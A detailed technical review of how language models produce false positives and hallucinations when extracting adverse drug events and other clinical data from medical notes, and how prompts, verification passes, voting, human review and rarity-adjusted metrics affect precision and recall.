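In *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*, a language model made 29,788 predictions from patients' records. Of these predictions, 134 were false positives, and reviewers confirmed that 38 of those were the model's errors. The most common cause was attaching an event to the wrong date.

The paper counts two of the 134 as strict hallucinations. In both, the model reported a confirmed recurrence when the radiology report described only suspicious findings. These are serious mistakes, but the findings gave some reason to suspect a recurrence, so "wrong status" seems a better description than "invention". The paper calls another eight errors "compositional hallucination" because the model linked a real event to the date of an unrelated note, which makes them wrong relations.

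The hallucination rate therefore depends heavily on the definition and denominator. The two strict cases are 1.5% of the false positives and 0.007% of all predictions. Adding the eight wrong dates raises the share of false positives to 7.5%, while counting only entries with no support in the record could lower it to zero.

#### Vague wording in pathology reports

*Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* reports 21 false positives in 864 test cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on synthetic breast cancer reports. Typically, the model filled in a field that should have stayed empty when the wording was vague or generic. Synthetic reports are probably tidier than real ones, so a hospital may see more false positives.

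### When the reference is wrong

Reviewers thought that 45 of GPT-5.2's false positives were probably correct. One came from a note that said "Spastic paraparesis", which means stiffness and partial weakness in both legs, but the reference did not list weakness or spasticity. Accepting all 45 would raise GPT-5.2's precision from 0.76 to 0.89 and would mean that the reference had missed about 14% of the known findings in the notes.

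A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist independently labeled the reference and disagreed on 165 of the 1,700 decisions. The neurologist then reviewed those cases and switched to the student's label in 72 of them (44%). Nobody rechecked the 1,535 decisions on which the two had agreed, so anything both had overlooked stayed out of the reference.

GPT-5.2's corrected precision may be too high. The reviewers read each disputed answer alongside the excerpt the model had selected to support it, which could have made them more willing to accept the answer. They also did not recheck the 262 answers that matched the reference, some of which could be wrong. Reviewing only a model's apparent errors can raise its precision but not lower it, so the researchers' decision to keep their original scores was sensible.

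Bejan and colleagues found that only 22 of their 261 false positives (8%) were real harms missing from the reference annotations. For example, one note described a patient as "treated with ipilimumab c/b hypophysitis and colitis", where "c/b" means "complicated by". The causal link is explicit, but the annotators missed it. The share is probably smaller than in the multiple sclerosis study because the older GPT models made so many errors about cause and because clinical experts had spent years annotating the records.

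The lung cancer study may have had the least reliable reference. Reviewers attributed 38 of the 134 false positives to model errors, and a thoracic radiologist then checked the other 96 against the patients' scans. In 32, the model's reasoning was accurate and the study's design was at fault. The paper's only other category is registry errors, which would account for the remaining 64, nearly half of all the false positives, if every case fits one of the three categories.

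Some disagreements have no clear answer. Guillot and colleagues had GPT-4's extractions about CAR-T therapy checked by two clinicians, who found it hard to judge when an event had happened. The notes mixed calendar dates with counts of days since treatment and included text copied from earlier notes. The clinicians also saw plain text without the usual section headings and time stamps. If an old fever reappears in copied text, one reviewer may call it a current adverse event and another may call it history, and the model will be wrong according to one of them.

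Who does the second reading also matters. In the Australian study of injecting drug use, the clinician who reviewed the model's errors had also made the original labels, so they knew the labelling rules well but may have been slow to recognise their own mistakes.

### A real quotation can support a false conclusion

Reading every error by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic checks. In the study of 46 models by Mukherjee and colleagues, the models' answers included quotations from the notes as evidence. The researchers used string matching to check whether the quoted text appeared in the note. They put the results in a supplement, and the article itself gives no rate of invented quotations.

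The check can catch invented quotations. If a model listed dizziness as an adverse effect of losartan and quoted "patient reports dizziness", the search would not find those words in the lisinopril note. But the invented adverse effect would pass the check if the model instead quoted "switched to losartan", which is in the note but is unrelated to dizziness.

Over-inclusive extractions pass a string search more easily because they start from real text. "No angioedema" and "Allergy: penicillin (rash)" are both exact quotations. In the multiple sclerosis study, GPT-5.2 gave an excerpt with every answer, but reviewers judged 38 of its positive answers to be wrong. If the model copied phrases such as "No ataxia" and "Baclofen prescribed" exactly, they would pass the search, which would then have caught few or none of the 38 errors.

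String matching can also reject a good answer. As with extracted entities, if a model corrects a typo while copying, an exact search will not find the quotation. The share of quotations that fail is not a hallucination rate either, because some failures are harmless changes to the text and some hallucinations come with a genuine quotation.

### What published hallucination rates count

Some high hallucination rates come from broad definitions. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports rates of 23% to 25% for four models that summarised reports of mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. In about 45% of the hallucinations, the model gave the wrong side for the vessel, and in another 31% it named the wrong vessel as reopened. If a report describes the left artery and the model writes "right", most of the entry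 still comes from the report. Other errors were inventions. For example, a version of Mistral 7B described an artery that the findings never mentioned. The overall rate combines both kinds of error, either of which could mislead a doctor.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) counts only nonexistent SNOMED CT codes as hallucinations. This is different from inventing a disorder, because a model could correctly extract "dry cough" from the lisinopril note and then give it a made-up code. The researchers also gave models the correct phrases in advance and concluded that poor entity extraction could not fully explain the invented codes. Software can detect nonexistent codes by lookup, but a real code for the wrong disorder would pass that test and not count as a hallucination under this definition.

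*Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) counted unsupported facts separately from facts that contradicted the source, using 100 summaries of discharge reports from each of several open models. DeepSeek-V2 produced less than a third as many unsupported facts as Phi-3 (46 versus 150), but almost as many that contradicted the source (102 versus 111).

#### GPT-4's summaries of consultations

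*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% across studies of medical summaries. The lowest rate matches the result in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors checked each sentence of the notes against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

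The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). They also marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as clinically relevant but missing from the notes. If nobody corrected them, 44% of the hallucinations could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions.

The hallucinations fell into four types, most of which are broader than invention:

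| Type | Meaning | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | information with no evidence in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | denial of a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | mixing of unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | a cause that the transcript does not state | 20 |

Fabrication is the type closest to a hallucinated extraction, and it alone affected 0.63% of sentences. Including the causality type makes a much larger difference for ADEs. Many of the 186 errors about cause that Bejan and colleagues found would then count as hallucinations, because the model asserted a link that the note did not state. The share of their false positives classed as hallucinations could rise from at most 3% to as much as 75%, even though the models' answers would be the same.

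The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts in the transcript and then write the note from that list. This experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, compared with nine in an experiment that used a structured prompt without the extra step. The paper also describes one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes and another that began with a deliberately faulty note. The total supposedly covers only GPT-4's notes, so it is unclear how these two experiments were counted. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they were testing.

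#### Why the summary rates do not transfer

A hospital cannot use 1.47% to estimate what share of extracted entries will be invented, because the figure is a percentage of sentences. One sentence of a summary might mention two drugs, a cough and the absence of angioedema, and an extraction program would return each of these as a separate entry. A sentence with any false details counts as one hallucinated sentence, however many it contains.

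Summaries also require more writing than extraction. A clinical note is expected to have a plan, and a model may invent one when the source has none. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, reviewers found that a GPT model invented details of follow-up appointments in 11 cases and advice about when to return to hospital in seven. A program that lists only drugs and disorders doesn't have to write these sections. However, the most frequent hallucination in that study could also affect extraction. In 15 cases, the model filled in text that had been removed to protect the patient's privacy, for example with "headache". Research collections of clinical notes often contain similar gaps.

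The omission rate is even less comparable with recall. The doctors counted a missing sentence only if it was clinically relevant, but the denominator includes every sentence of the transcript, relevant or not. Subtracting GPT-4's omission rate of 3.45% from 100% therefore does not give its recall. With about 110 sentences per consultation, the rate works out to almost four relevant omissions in each, and calculating recall would also require the number of relevant facts.

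In tests of factual guessing, the model has to answer from memory, and the "hallucination rate" is how often it guesses when it does not know the answer. An extraction model has the note in its prompt, so that rate does not predict how often it would add a disorder that the note does not mention.

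## What reduces false positives?

The best-measured way to reduce false positives is to tell the model what not to report. In a 2026 test on Chinese clinical notes, adding inclusion and exclusion rules to the prompt cut DeepSeek-V3's false positives from about 38 to 15 per 1,000 notes, and the model also missed fewer ADEs. Checking that the model's quotations appear in the note can remove invented entries, but these are a small share of false positives. Second passes, voting and human review can catch other errors, but there is less evidence for them and they can also remove correct entries.

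| Remedy | False positives it can remove | How it can lower recall |
|---|---|---|
| Matching quotations | invented words | discards correct entries that the model reworded |
| Second pass | misread negation, time, person or cause | rejects correct entries by mistake |
| Rules and similar cases in the prompt | entries outside the task's definition | may exclude borderline ADEs |
| Voting | errors that only a minority of runs or models make | drops entries that only a minority finds |
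| Passing on uncertain entries | errors made with low confidence | loses entries if nobody reviews them |

### Matching quotations to the note

The simplest check requires the model to copy the words that support each entry, so that software can search the note for them. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a 2026 study protocol, plans a strict version in which the model puts tags around each finding in the note's text and software discards any tagged words that do not match the note exactly. The researchers will count the discarded words as hallucinations, separately from mistakes about text that is in the note.

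This check can improve precision only by removing fabricated extractions. In the cancer immunotherapy notes that Bejan and colleagues studied, removing all of them would have raised GPT-4o's precision from 0.445 to about 0.454 at most.

A genuine quotation may not fully support the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang (2026) had 14 models answer 222 synthetic clinical questions from four practice guidelines and support each claim with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. A claim linking a drug to a cough probably needs less support than a claim about treatment, so the gap may be smaller for extraction.

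Looking up codes also fails to catch real codes that are applied wrongly. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, GPT-5 produced "nonsense" codes, which do not exist, about as often as it misapplied real ones, so a lookup would have caught only about half of the errors.

An exact search lowers recall by discarding correct entries that the model reworded. None of these three studies reports how many correct entries are lost this way.

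### A second pass over each entry

In a second pass, a model receives the note and an extracted entry and checks whether the note supports the entry. A quotation search accepts the entry lisinopril–angioedema, but the model can reject it because it can take into account the "No" before "angioedema" in the note.

*VERGE* (2026) describes a detailed version for finding symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer in clinical notes. One model turns the extracted findings into seven standard claims. It has no access to the note, so it cannot add evidence or change a label. Software then compares each supporting quotation with the note and grades the match from "strong" to "none". Next, a language model checks several things that a text search cannot:

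- whether the note affirms the finding or denies it
- whether the finding concerns the patient or someone else
- whether the timing is right
- whether the quoted words directly support the claim

Claims about family history must also name a blood relative and the right type of cancer. The system marks doubtful claims for refinement instead of deleting them, which should limit the loss of correct entries.

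Whether a second pass improves F1 depends on how many correct entries it rejects. Suppose a model finds 80 of 100 reference entries and adds 20 false ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. If the second pass removes 12 false entries and 4 correct ones, precision rises to 0.90 and recall falls to 0.76, for an F1 of 0.83. If it removes 12 of each, precision rises to 0.89, but recall falls to 0.68 and F1 to 0.77.

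A checker given only the extracted entries also cannot restore what the first pass missed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this "omission blindness". The system it describes extracts facts from medical consultations and then audits them. The audit dropped 9 facts as unsupported, 43 as duplicates and 62 as details not expected in a clinical note. The unsupported facts were only 8% of those dropped, which fits the finding that most false positives have some basis in the source.

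#### Asking the model to correct its own errors

*Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (2023) had models check their own answers and point to the words that supported each one. Asking for this evidence improved F1 on short passages about whether a patient was still taking a drug.

According to a review by Kim and colleagues, Zhang and Liao (2025) prompted GPT-4 to identify and correct its own extraction errors, and it reached an F1 of 0.921 for mentions of adverse reactions. It outperformed fine-tuned Llama and DeepSeek models on the same collections. The review lists no measure of uncertainty and no test on outside data. It also gives only F1, which does not show whether the corrections removed false positives or recovered missed mentions.

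Researchers can study a model's errors and write instructions to prevent them. In *Enhancing early detection of cognitive decline in the elderly*, this approach gave GPT-4 its best result, with 31 wrong answers, but changing the prompt sometimes caused new errors. Hu and colleagues' error-based rules also had mixed effects on GPT-4's precision.

### Adding rules and similar cases to the prompt

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval-augmented generation in *Intelligent Framework for Adverse Drug Event Identification Using Large Language Models*. In this method, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant material to the prompt. Their collection contained 5,144 annotated Chinese clinical notes, so the model received examples of earlier cases rather than facts about drugs.

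The software splits a new note into overlapping passages of three sentences, turns each passage into a vector, and finds the five stored cases with the most similar vectors. Each case has a reference annotation listing the sentence, the drugs and the reactions. The software adds the cases and their annotations to a "Reference Knowledge" section of the prompt, so the model has five worked examples that resemble the note. For the lisinopril note, the search might return the case of another patient who developed a cough on a similar drug.

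The study compared three prompts. The first contained only the task and the output format. The second added rules for recognising an ADE, such as timing and words that imply a cause, and told the model to exclude past ADEs, preventive treatment and reactions that a drug did not cause. The third added the retrieved cases to these rules.

They tested models from late 2024 and early 2025 on 2,510 notes, about half of which described an ADE:

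| Model | Task only: precision | Task only: recall | + rules: precision | + rules: recall | + rules and cases: precision | + rules and cases: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 3.5-8K | 0.967 | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.956 | 0.854 | 0.983 | 0.908 | 0.982 | 0.947 |
| GPT-4o | 0.962 | 0.642 | 0.984 | 0.699 | 0.973 | 0.924 |

Retrieval mainly helped the models find ADEs that they had missed. GPT-4o's recall rose from 0.699 with rules alone to 0.924 with retrieved cases, while its precision fell by about one point. DeepSeek-V3's precision hardly changed. Only ERNIE's precision, which had fallen with the rules, rose with retrieval.

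#### When few notes contain an ADE

High precision is easier to achieve when half the notes contain an ADE. Ma and colleagues also reported results for DeepSeek-V3 at a prevalence of about 4.6%. The last two columns follow from their published rates:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 1,000 notes | Missed ADE notes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.509 | 0.855 | 38 | 7 |
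| + rules | 0.739 | 0.906 | 15 | 4 |
| + rules and cases | 0.719 | 0.945 | 17 | 3 |

The rules removed about 23 false alarms per 1,000 notes. Adding retrieved cases brought back about two false alarms but also found about two more ADE notes, which a safety team would probably consider worthwhile. The study of GPT-5 and procedure codes also found signs that detailed general rules helped more than example sentences.

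These figures, which Ma and colleagues present as a test on real-world notes, look like the first test recalculated with fewer ADE notes. Recall and the false alarm rate differ by at most about 0.002 between the two tests. The stated prevalence also does not fit the source of the notes. The researchers say they sampled from 19,983 records, but by their own counts at least 5,062 of these (25%) described an ADE. The table therefore shows what the same accuracy would mean where ADEs are rarer, and is not independent evidence that the method works on new notes. All the notes, including the retrieved cases, also came from the same group of hospitals.

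The scores also leave out some false positives because they are calculated per note, and a note with an ADE counts as correct if the model names at least one of the right drugs or reactions. Adding three false ADEs to that note would not change precision. When the researchers required every sentence, drug and reaction to match, the models with retrieval got only 55% to 59% of the ADE notes right. In the notes where DeepSeek-V3 found the right sentence but not the right entities, its most common error was omitting a reaction.

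#### Choosing the examples

Choosing prompt examples for their similarity to the note can also reduce false positives. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on detecting medical errors in clinical notes, such examples cut the false-positive rate by about 15%, while randomly chosen examples raised it. Annotation guidelines seem to help mainly with missed entities, since *Efficient medical NER with limited data* found that adding them to prompts with examples raised recall and F1 in most cases.

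### Voting between runs and between models

A generative model can give different answers to the same prompt because the software picks each token partly at random. One remedy is to run the prompt several times and keep only the entries that appear in most of the answers. If an entry appears in each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that it appears in at least three of five is

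P(keep) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If the model invents dizziness in 30% of runs, the vote would keep it 16% of the time. But if the model misreads "No angioedema" in 95% of runs, the vote would almost always keep the error. Voting can also remove correct entries. If the model finds a real ADE in only 40% of runs, the vote would keep it 32% of the time, so recall for that ADE would be lower than with a single run.

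Few researchers have measured how much extraction varies between runs. According to Kim and colleagues, one common weakness of drug-safety studies is relying on a single run without estimating variation. A model can repeat the same wrong answer every time, so agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy.

Voting among models works better when they make different mistakes. In the cognitive decline study, GPT-4 made 31 errors, and two trained models of older types made 23 and 22. At least one model was wrong on 63 cases, but all three were wrong on two. The published overlaps imply that at least two models were wrong on 11 cases, so a majority vote on yes-or-no answers would have made 11 errors, half as many as the best single model.

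#### Three models on vaccine reports

Li, Viswaroopan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Entity Recognition Using Ensembles of Deep Learning*, tested this idea on adverse events after COVID-19 vaccination. Their collection had 621 VAERS reports, 9,133 tweets and 131 Reddit posts. They combined a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with BioBERT and a recurrent neural network, an older kind of tagger, and kept the answer that most of the three gave. The F1 scores for adverse events were:

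| Model | Strict F1 | Relaxed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted only | 0.270 | 0.417 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.632 | 0.648 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.763 | 0.871 |
| BioBERT | 0.786 | 0.905 |
| Majority vote of the three trained models | 0.925 | 0.934 |

The vote improved on BioBERT by 14 points under strict matching but only 3 under relaxed matching. The strict result is probably too high, because Li and colleagues' error analysis lists 74 missed adverse events and 37 with the wrong boundaries out of 811, which implies a strict F1 of about 0.87 to 0.89. That would still be a clear improvement over BioBERT.

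With three voters, GPT-3.5 could change the outcome only where the two taggers disagreed, which may explain why adding a much weaker model did no harm. The finding is therefore mostly evidence for combining taggers, with a generative model to break ties.

The combined system returned 41 false adverse events and missed 74. Li and colleagues do not report precision and recall for the individual models, so it is unknown how many false positives the vote removed. On the n2c2 summaries, a vote among the taggers that Prioleau and colleagues trained raised precision for adverse drug events but lowered recall by 10 points.

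#### Errors that models share

Voting cannot remove a mistake that all the models make. In Ma and colleagues' study, all three models were wrong about the same 15 notes, and 12 of these errors were false positives. In five of the 12, the note described a risk or a precaution, such as stopping amikacin, an antibiotic, to protect the kidneys. Three more were reactions to blood transfusions, which the annotators did not count as drug harm. Another was low blood sugar in a patient on insulin whose doctor had reduced the dose. The annotators thought the note gave too little evidence that insulin was the cause, but many pharmacists might disagree.

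The 15 errors common to all three models probably remained despite retrieval, although Ma and colleagues write that retrieval can correct them. Their error counts fit only the results with retrieval in use. Without it, GPT-4o missed about 440 ADE notes, but the counts include only 73 errors unique to GPT-4o and the 15 common to all three models. The other two models made too few errors to share the rest.

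### Passing uncertain records to another model or a person

A program can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low. Dropping these entries has the same effect as raising the threshold, but recall need not fall if a stronger model or a person decides whether to keep them.

In *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events*, Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues built such a cascade for BIFAP, a Spanish database with more than 2 billion free-text records from 30 million patients. The cascade looks for suicidal behaviour, which diagnosis codes often miss, rather than ADEs. A BERT-type model, XLM-RoBERTa, first sorts each text into completed suicide, attempted suicide, suicidal thoughts or unrelated. If the model's confidence is below a set threshold, the text goes to Qwen2.5 7B, a generative model, or to a human reviewer.

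XLM-RoBERTa passed 9% of the texts to the slower second-stage model. The reported preliminary F1 scores were 0.968 for completed suicide and 0.931 for suicidal thoughts. These scores do not measure how many of the first model's errors the second model corrected.

The researchers acknowledge that human review of the uncertain texts is impractical at this scale. If the 9% applied to all 2 billion records, people would have to read 180 million records. At one minute each, that would take 3 million hours. A hospital that processes a few hundred notes a day would have only a few dozen to review each day.

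The cascade also doesn't correct confident errors. If a tagger wrongly gives "angioedema" a 0.95 probability of being a current disorder, nobody will check it again. A first stage that discards records instead of passing them on can also severely lower recall, as Katz and colleagues found when they filtered the Manitoba notes.

#### Training a tagger on a generative model's answers

Another way to combine the two kinds of model is distillation, in which a large model labels text and a small one learns from the labels. *Distilling Large Language Models for Biomedical Knowledge Extraction* (2023) was an early test of this on ADEs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored far below the best systems trained for the task when prompted directly. But PubMedBERT, trained only on GPT-3.5's labels, was about as accurate as those systems on a standard ADE test.

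A small model trained on a teacher model's labels can outperform the teacher if the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern that the small model could learn. It will still reproduce consistent mistakes, such as labelling every old allergy as an ADE. Like any tagger, it marks words in the source text, so there is no need to check that its quotations appear there.

### What human reviewers catch

A reviewer who checks a model's entries against the note can remove every kind of false positive described so far, including those that pass a quotation search. At a prevalence of 4.6%, DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval would flag about 60 of every 1,000 notes, and a pharmacist who read them would find an ADE in about 43. The other two or three notes with an ADE would be among the 940 left unread. Reviewing only what the model returns therefore raises precision but cannot raise recall, and it lowers recall if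 the reviewer rejects a correct entry.

Small reviews provide little evidence of how well this works. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a clinician reviewed ten extracted facts and agreed that the quotations supported all of them. This could easily happen even if 10% of all extracted facts were unsupported. The automatic audit had also approved all ten, so the sample contained no known errors for the clinician to catch.

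Reviewers also need a reliable standard. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared a model's output with data that staff had entered for radiotherapy patients. In the test set, the model gave a specific value that differed from the database in 8.6% of cases. But the staff's entries were wrong in about 7.5% of cases, often because of corrections, time pressure or ambiguous dates. Some of the values counted as model errors were therefore probably correct.

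#### Do reviewers accept wrong suggestions?

People may accept a computer's suggestions too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Kim and colleagues name it as a risk in drug-safety work but do not report how often reviewers approve a false ADE. They recommend that reviewers treat each output as a candidate, verify it independently and refer unclear cases to someone else. They say these controls still need testing.

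The same bias could affect the reference annotations. In Ma and colleagues' study, a separate model, Qwen-turbo, labelled the notes first, and clinical pharmacists then corrected its labels. Two reviewers agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.86), but both had seen the same suggestions, so some of their agreement could come from accepting the same mistakes. Qwen-turbo was not one of the three models being tested, which avoids directly favouring any of them, but a pharmacist could still overlook an ADE that Qwen-turbo missed. If a tested model then found that ADE, the evaluation would count its correct answer as a false positive.

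The Spanish project has a greater risk of this kind. Qwen2.5 14B labelled 5,040 texts before experts reviewed them, and a smaller model from the same family later decided uncertain cases. The experts agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. If they tended to accept the larger model's labels, mistakes that both models made would count as correct, and the smaller model's score would be too high.

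To measure how much a model's suggestions bias reviewers, researchers would need reviewers to label some notes without suggestions and comparable notes with them, including some suggestions known to be wrong. The share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept would indicate what share of the model's false positives is likely to remain after review.

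## How accurate must extraction be for each use?

The accuracy a program needs depends on how its output is used. A pharmacist who reads every flagged note can work with a program whose flags are mostly wrong, because dismissing a false one takes a few minutes. A program that writes entries into patients' records without review must produce far fewer false positives, since each one could affect treatment for years. Adverse drug events are much rarer in ordinary notes than in most test sets, so precision in routine use will be lower than the published figures.

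### How rarity lowers precision

The share of a model's flags that are correct depends on how many of the notes contain an ADE. Suppose a model flags 90% of the notes with an ADE (a recall of 0.90) and 5% of the notes without one. If 2% of 10,000 notes contain an ADE, the model correctly flags 180 of those 200 notes and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800, so only 180 of its 670 flags (27%) are correct. If 36% of the notes contain an ADE, 3,240 of its 3,560 flags (91%) are correct.

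In general, if π is the share of notes with an ADE, R is recall and f is the false alarm rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

| Notes with an ADE | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 36% | 3,240 | 320 | 91% |

Many test sets are near the bottom of this table or beyond it. About 33% of the Manitoba test notes had an ADE, as did 62% of the Swedish ones. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) warns that test sets enriched with the event of interest give precision estimates that are too optimistic. (CIOMS, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, is a Geneva body whose working groups include regulators, companies and academics.)

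Rarity alone does not change recall, but the way researchers collect ADE-rich notes can. If they search for notes that are likely to contain an ADE, they will tend to miss those in which the ADE is hard to recognise, and a model would probably miss these ADEs too. The Swedish researchers, for example, chose notes with a diagnosis code for drug harm. Doctors may describe a harm more plainly when it is serious enough to code, so recall could be higher on these notes than on ordinary ones.

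CIOMS describes a simple way to estimate precision, which is to run the model on a random sample of real notes and check everything it flags. The result applies only to that version of the model, and it gives no estimate of recall, because nobody has read the unflagged notes. Measuring recall takes much more work. If 2% of notes contain an ADE, someone would have to read about 5,000 random notes to find 100 that do.

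### What an error costs in each use

| Use | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging notes for a pharmacist | nobody reviews the harm, and the patient may stay on the drug | a few minutes of reading |
| Counting ADEs in a hospital | the count is too low | the count is too high, or shows a false trend |
| Finding new safety signals | doctors learn of a new harm late or never | staff investigate a harmless drug, or a real signal is harder to see |
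| Writing entries into a patient's record | the next prescriber gets no warning | the patient may go without a useful drug |

#### Flagging notes for a pharmacist

A precision as low as 27% may be good enough for this job. A pharmacist who reads the 670 flagged notes finds an ADE in one of every 3.7, compared with one in 50 when reading at random. At three minutes a note, reading the flagged notes takes about 34 hours, while reading all 10,000 would take 500.

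The model also misses 20 notes with an ADE. If nobody would otherwise have read the notes, the hospital still learns of 180 harms that it would have overlooked. But if the model replaces a full review by pharmacists, who would have caught most of those 20, a recall of 0.90 may be too low.

Besides taking time to review, false flags could make staff trust the system less. CIOMS names poor experience with earlier systems as one reason drug-safety staff distrust new ones. A pharmacist who has dismissed three out of four flags may start to read the rest less carefully.

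#### Counting ADEs in a hospital

Misses and false positives partly cancel out in a count, so a model can give the right total by accident. In the example where 36% of notes are positive, the model flags 3,560 notes when the true number is 3,600. But where 2% are positive, it flags 670 when the true number is 200.

A hospital that knows the model's recall and false alarm rate can correct for this:

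true share = (flagged share − f) / (R − f)

When 2% of notes contain an ADE, the formula correctly gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. But when ADEs are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can make the estimate far too high or too low. If the false alarm rate is really 4% but the hospital assumes 5%, the model flags 572 of 10,000 notes and the formula gives 0.8%, less than half the true share.

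Trends in the number of flags are no more reliable. If the share of notes with an ADE doubled from 2% to 4%, flags would rise only from 670 to 840, a 25% increase. If a software update instead raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 6%, flags would rise by 15% with no change in the number of ADEs. A hospital that tracks ADEs over time therefore needs a low and, above all, stable false alarm rate. It should remeasure that rate after every change to the model or to how doctors write their notes.

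Counting also requires the program to recognise repeated mentions of the same event. One rash may be mentioned several times in a note, and again in later notes that doctors have copied from it.

#### Finding new safety signals

A safety signal is evidence that a drug may cause a harm not previously linked to it. Disproportionality analysis looks for signals by comparing how often a reaction appears with one drug and with others.

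False positives can hide a signal in such a comparison. Suppose a reaction occurs in 100 of 10,000 notes about a new drug and in 25 of every 10,000 about other drugs, a ratio of 4. A model with a recall of 0.90 and no false positives would find 90 and 22.5, so the ratio would still be 4. If the model also reported the reaction in 1% of the notes without it, it would flag about 189 and 122 notes, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. Missing the same share of cases for every drug is much less harmful, although the smaller counts make chance differences more likely.

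This argument assumes that misses are evenly spread, which may not be true for new harms. A language model has probably seen many texts that connect lisinopril with cough, but none that connect a new drug with a reaction nobody has yet described. It could therefore do well on known reactions and miss new ones, which matter most here. CIOMS recommends testing signal detection on historical signals as they stood when they first emerged, because well-known reactions have different reporting patterns.

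Most missed cases don't change anyone's conclusions, but if a serious harm from a widely used drug is missed, the drug could injure many people before anyone recognises the problem. CIOMS calls such late discoveries very rare but possibly dramatic for public health. False signals usually do less harm, because specialists investigate a signal in several steps before acting on it.

#### Writing entries into a patient's record

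Without review, the model in the 2% example would write 490 false entries and 180 correct ones. False entries would also accumulate across each patient's notes. If the false alarm rate were 5% and errors were independent, a patient with 50 ADE-free notes would have a 92% chance of at least one false entry.

Whether an entry is worth writing depends on its probability p of being correct, the benefit b of a correct entry and the harm h of a false one. Writing it helps on average only if

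p > h / (h + b)

If a false entry does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, p must be above 0.90. To reach a precision of 0.90 with the same recall, the model could make only 20 false entries in the 9,800 notes without an ADE. That false alarm rate, 0.2%, is one twenty-fifth of the rate in the example. Even at that rate, the patient with 50 notes would have almost a 10% chance of a false entry.

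A cautious model that misses many ADEs does less harm in this use, because a miss leaves the record unchanged. But misses can do harm if clinicians assume that the model has found every past reaction, because they may then stop asking the patient.

### F2 and the choice of threshold

F1 cannot reflect these differences, since it treats a miss and a false positive as equally costly. CIOMS advises organisations to set the balance between precision and recall by the relative costs of the two errors. A common alternative when misses are worse is

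F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. For example, a model with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50 has the same F1 (0.62) as a model with the figures reversed. Their F2 scores are 0.54 and 0.71, so F2 favours the model that finds more.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of counts:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

F2 weighs each miss (FN) as much as four false positives (FP). This ratio is a convention and isn't based on measured harm. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to dismiss a false flag, F2 equates a missed ADE with 12 minutes of work, but catching it may well be worth more. For automatic entries in a record, false positives should weigh more than misses, so F0.5, which weighs one false positive as much as four misses, would suit better.

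### The Dutch benchmark

Murphy and colleagues designed their evaluation for two of these uses, flagging notes for review and counting ADEs. They trained four BERT-type models and an older recurrent network on 102 Dutch progress notes from an Amsterdam intensive care unit. Doctors wrote each note on the patient's last day in the unit, and every note mentioned kidney injury caused by a drug. The notes contained just over 600 drug–disorder pairs annotated as ADEs, which made up 0.64% of the pairs used for training.

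The researchers left out generative models because they wanted models that a Dutch hospital could fine-tune and run. They also cited Hu and colleagues' finding that BioClinicalBERT beat GPT-4. The results are therefore evidence about taggers and thresholds, not generative models.

#### Scoring by unique ADE

As in the earlier kidney-injury example, the researchers grouped pairs that describe one clinical event into a unique ADE. Their easy rule requires extracting at least one of these pairs, which is enough to flag a note. Their hard rule requires extracting all of them, which is closer to what a detailed count needs.

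MedRoBERTa.nl, a model first trained on nearly 10 million Dutch hospital notes, did best. Moving from the F1 to the F2 threshold raised the share of unique ADEs it found from 37% to 60% under the easy rule and from 28% to 50% under the hard rule. About half of the 102 notes may have been in its original training data, so these figures could be somewhat too high.

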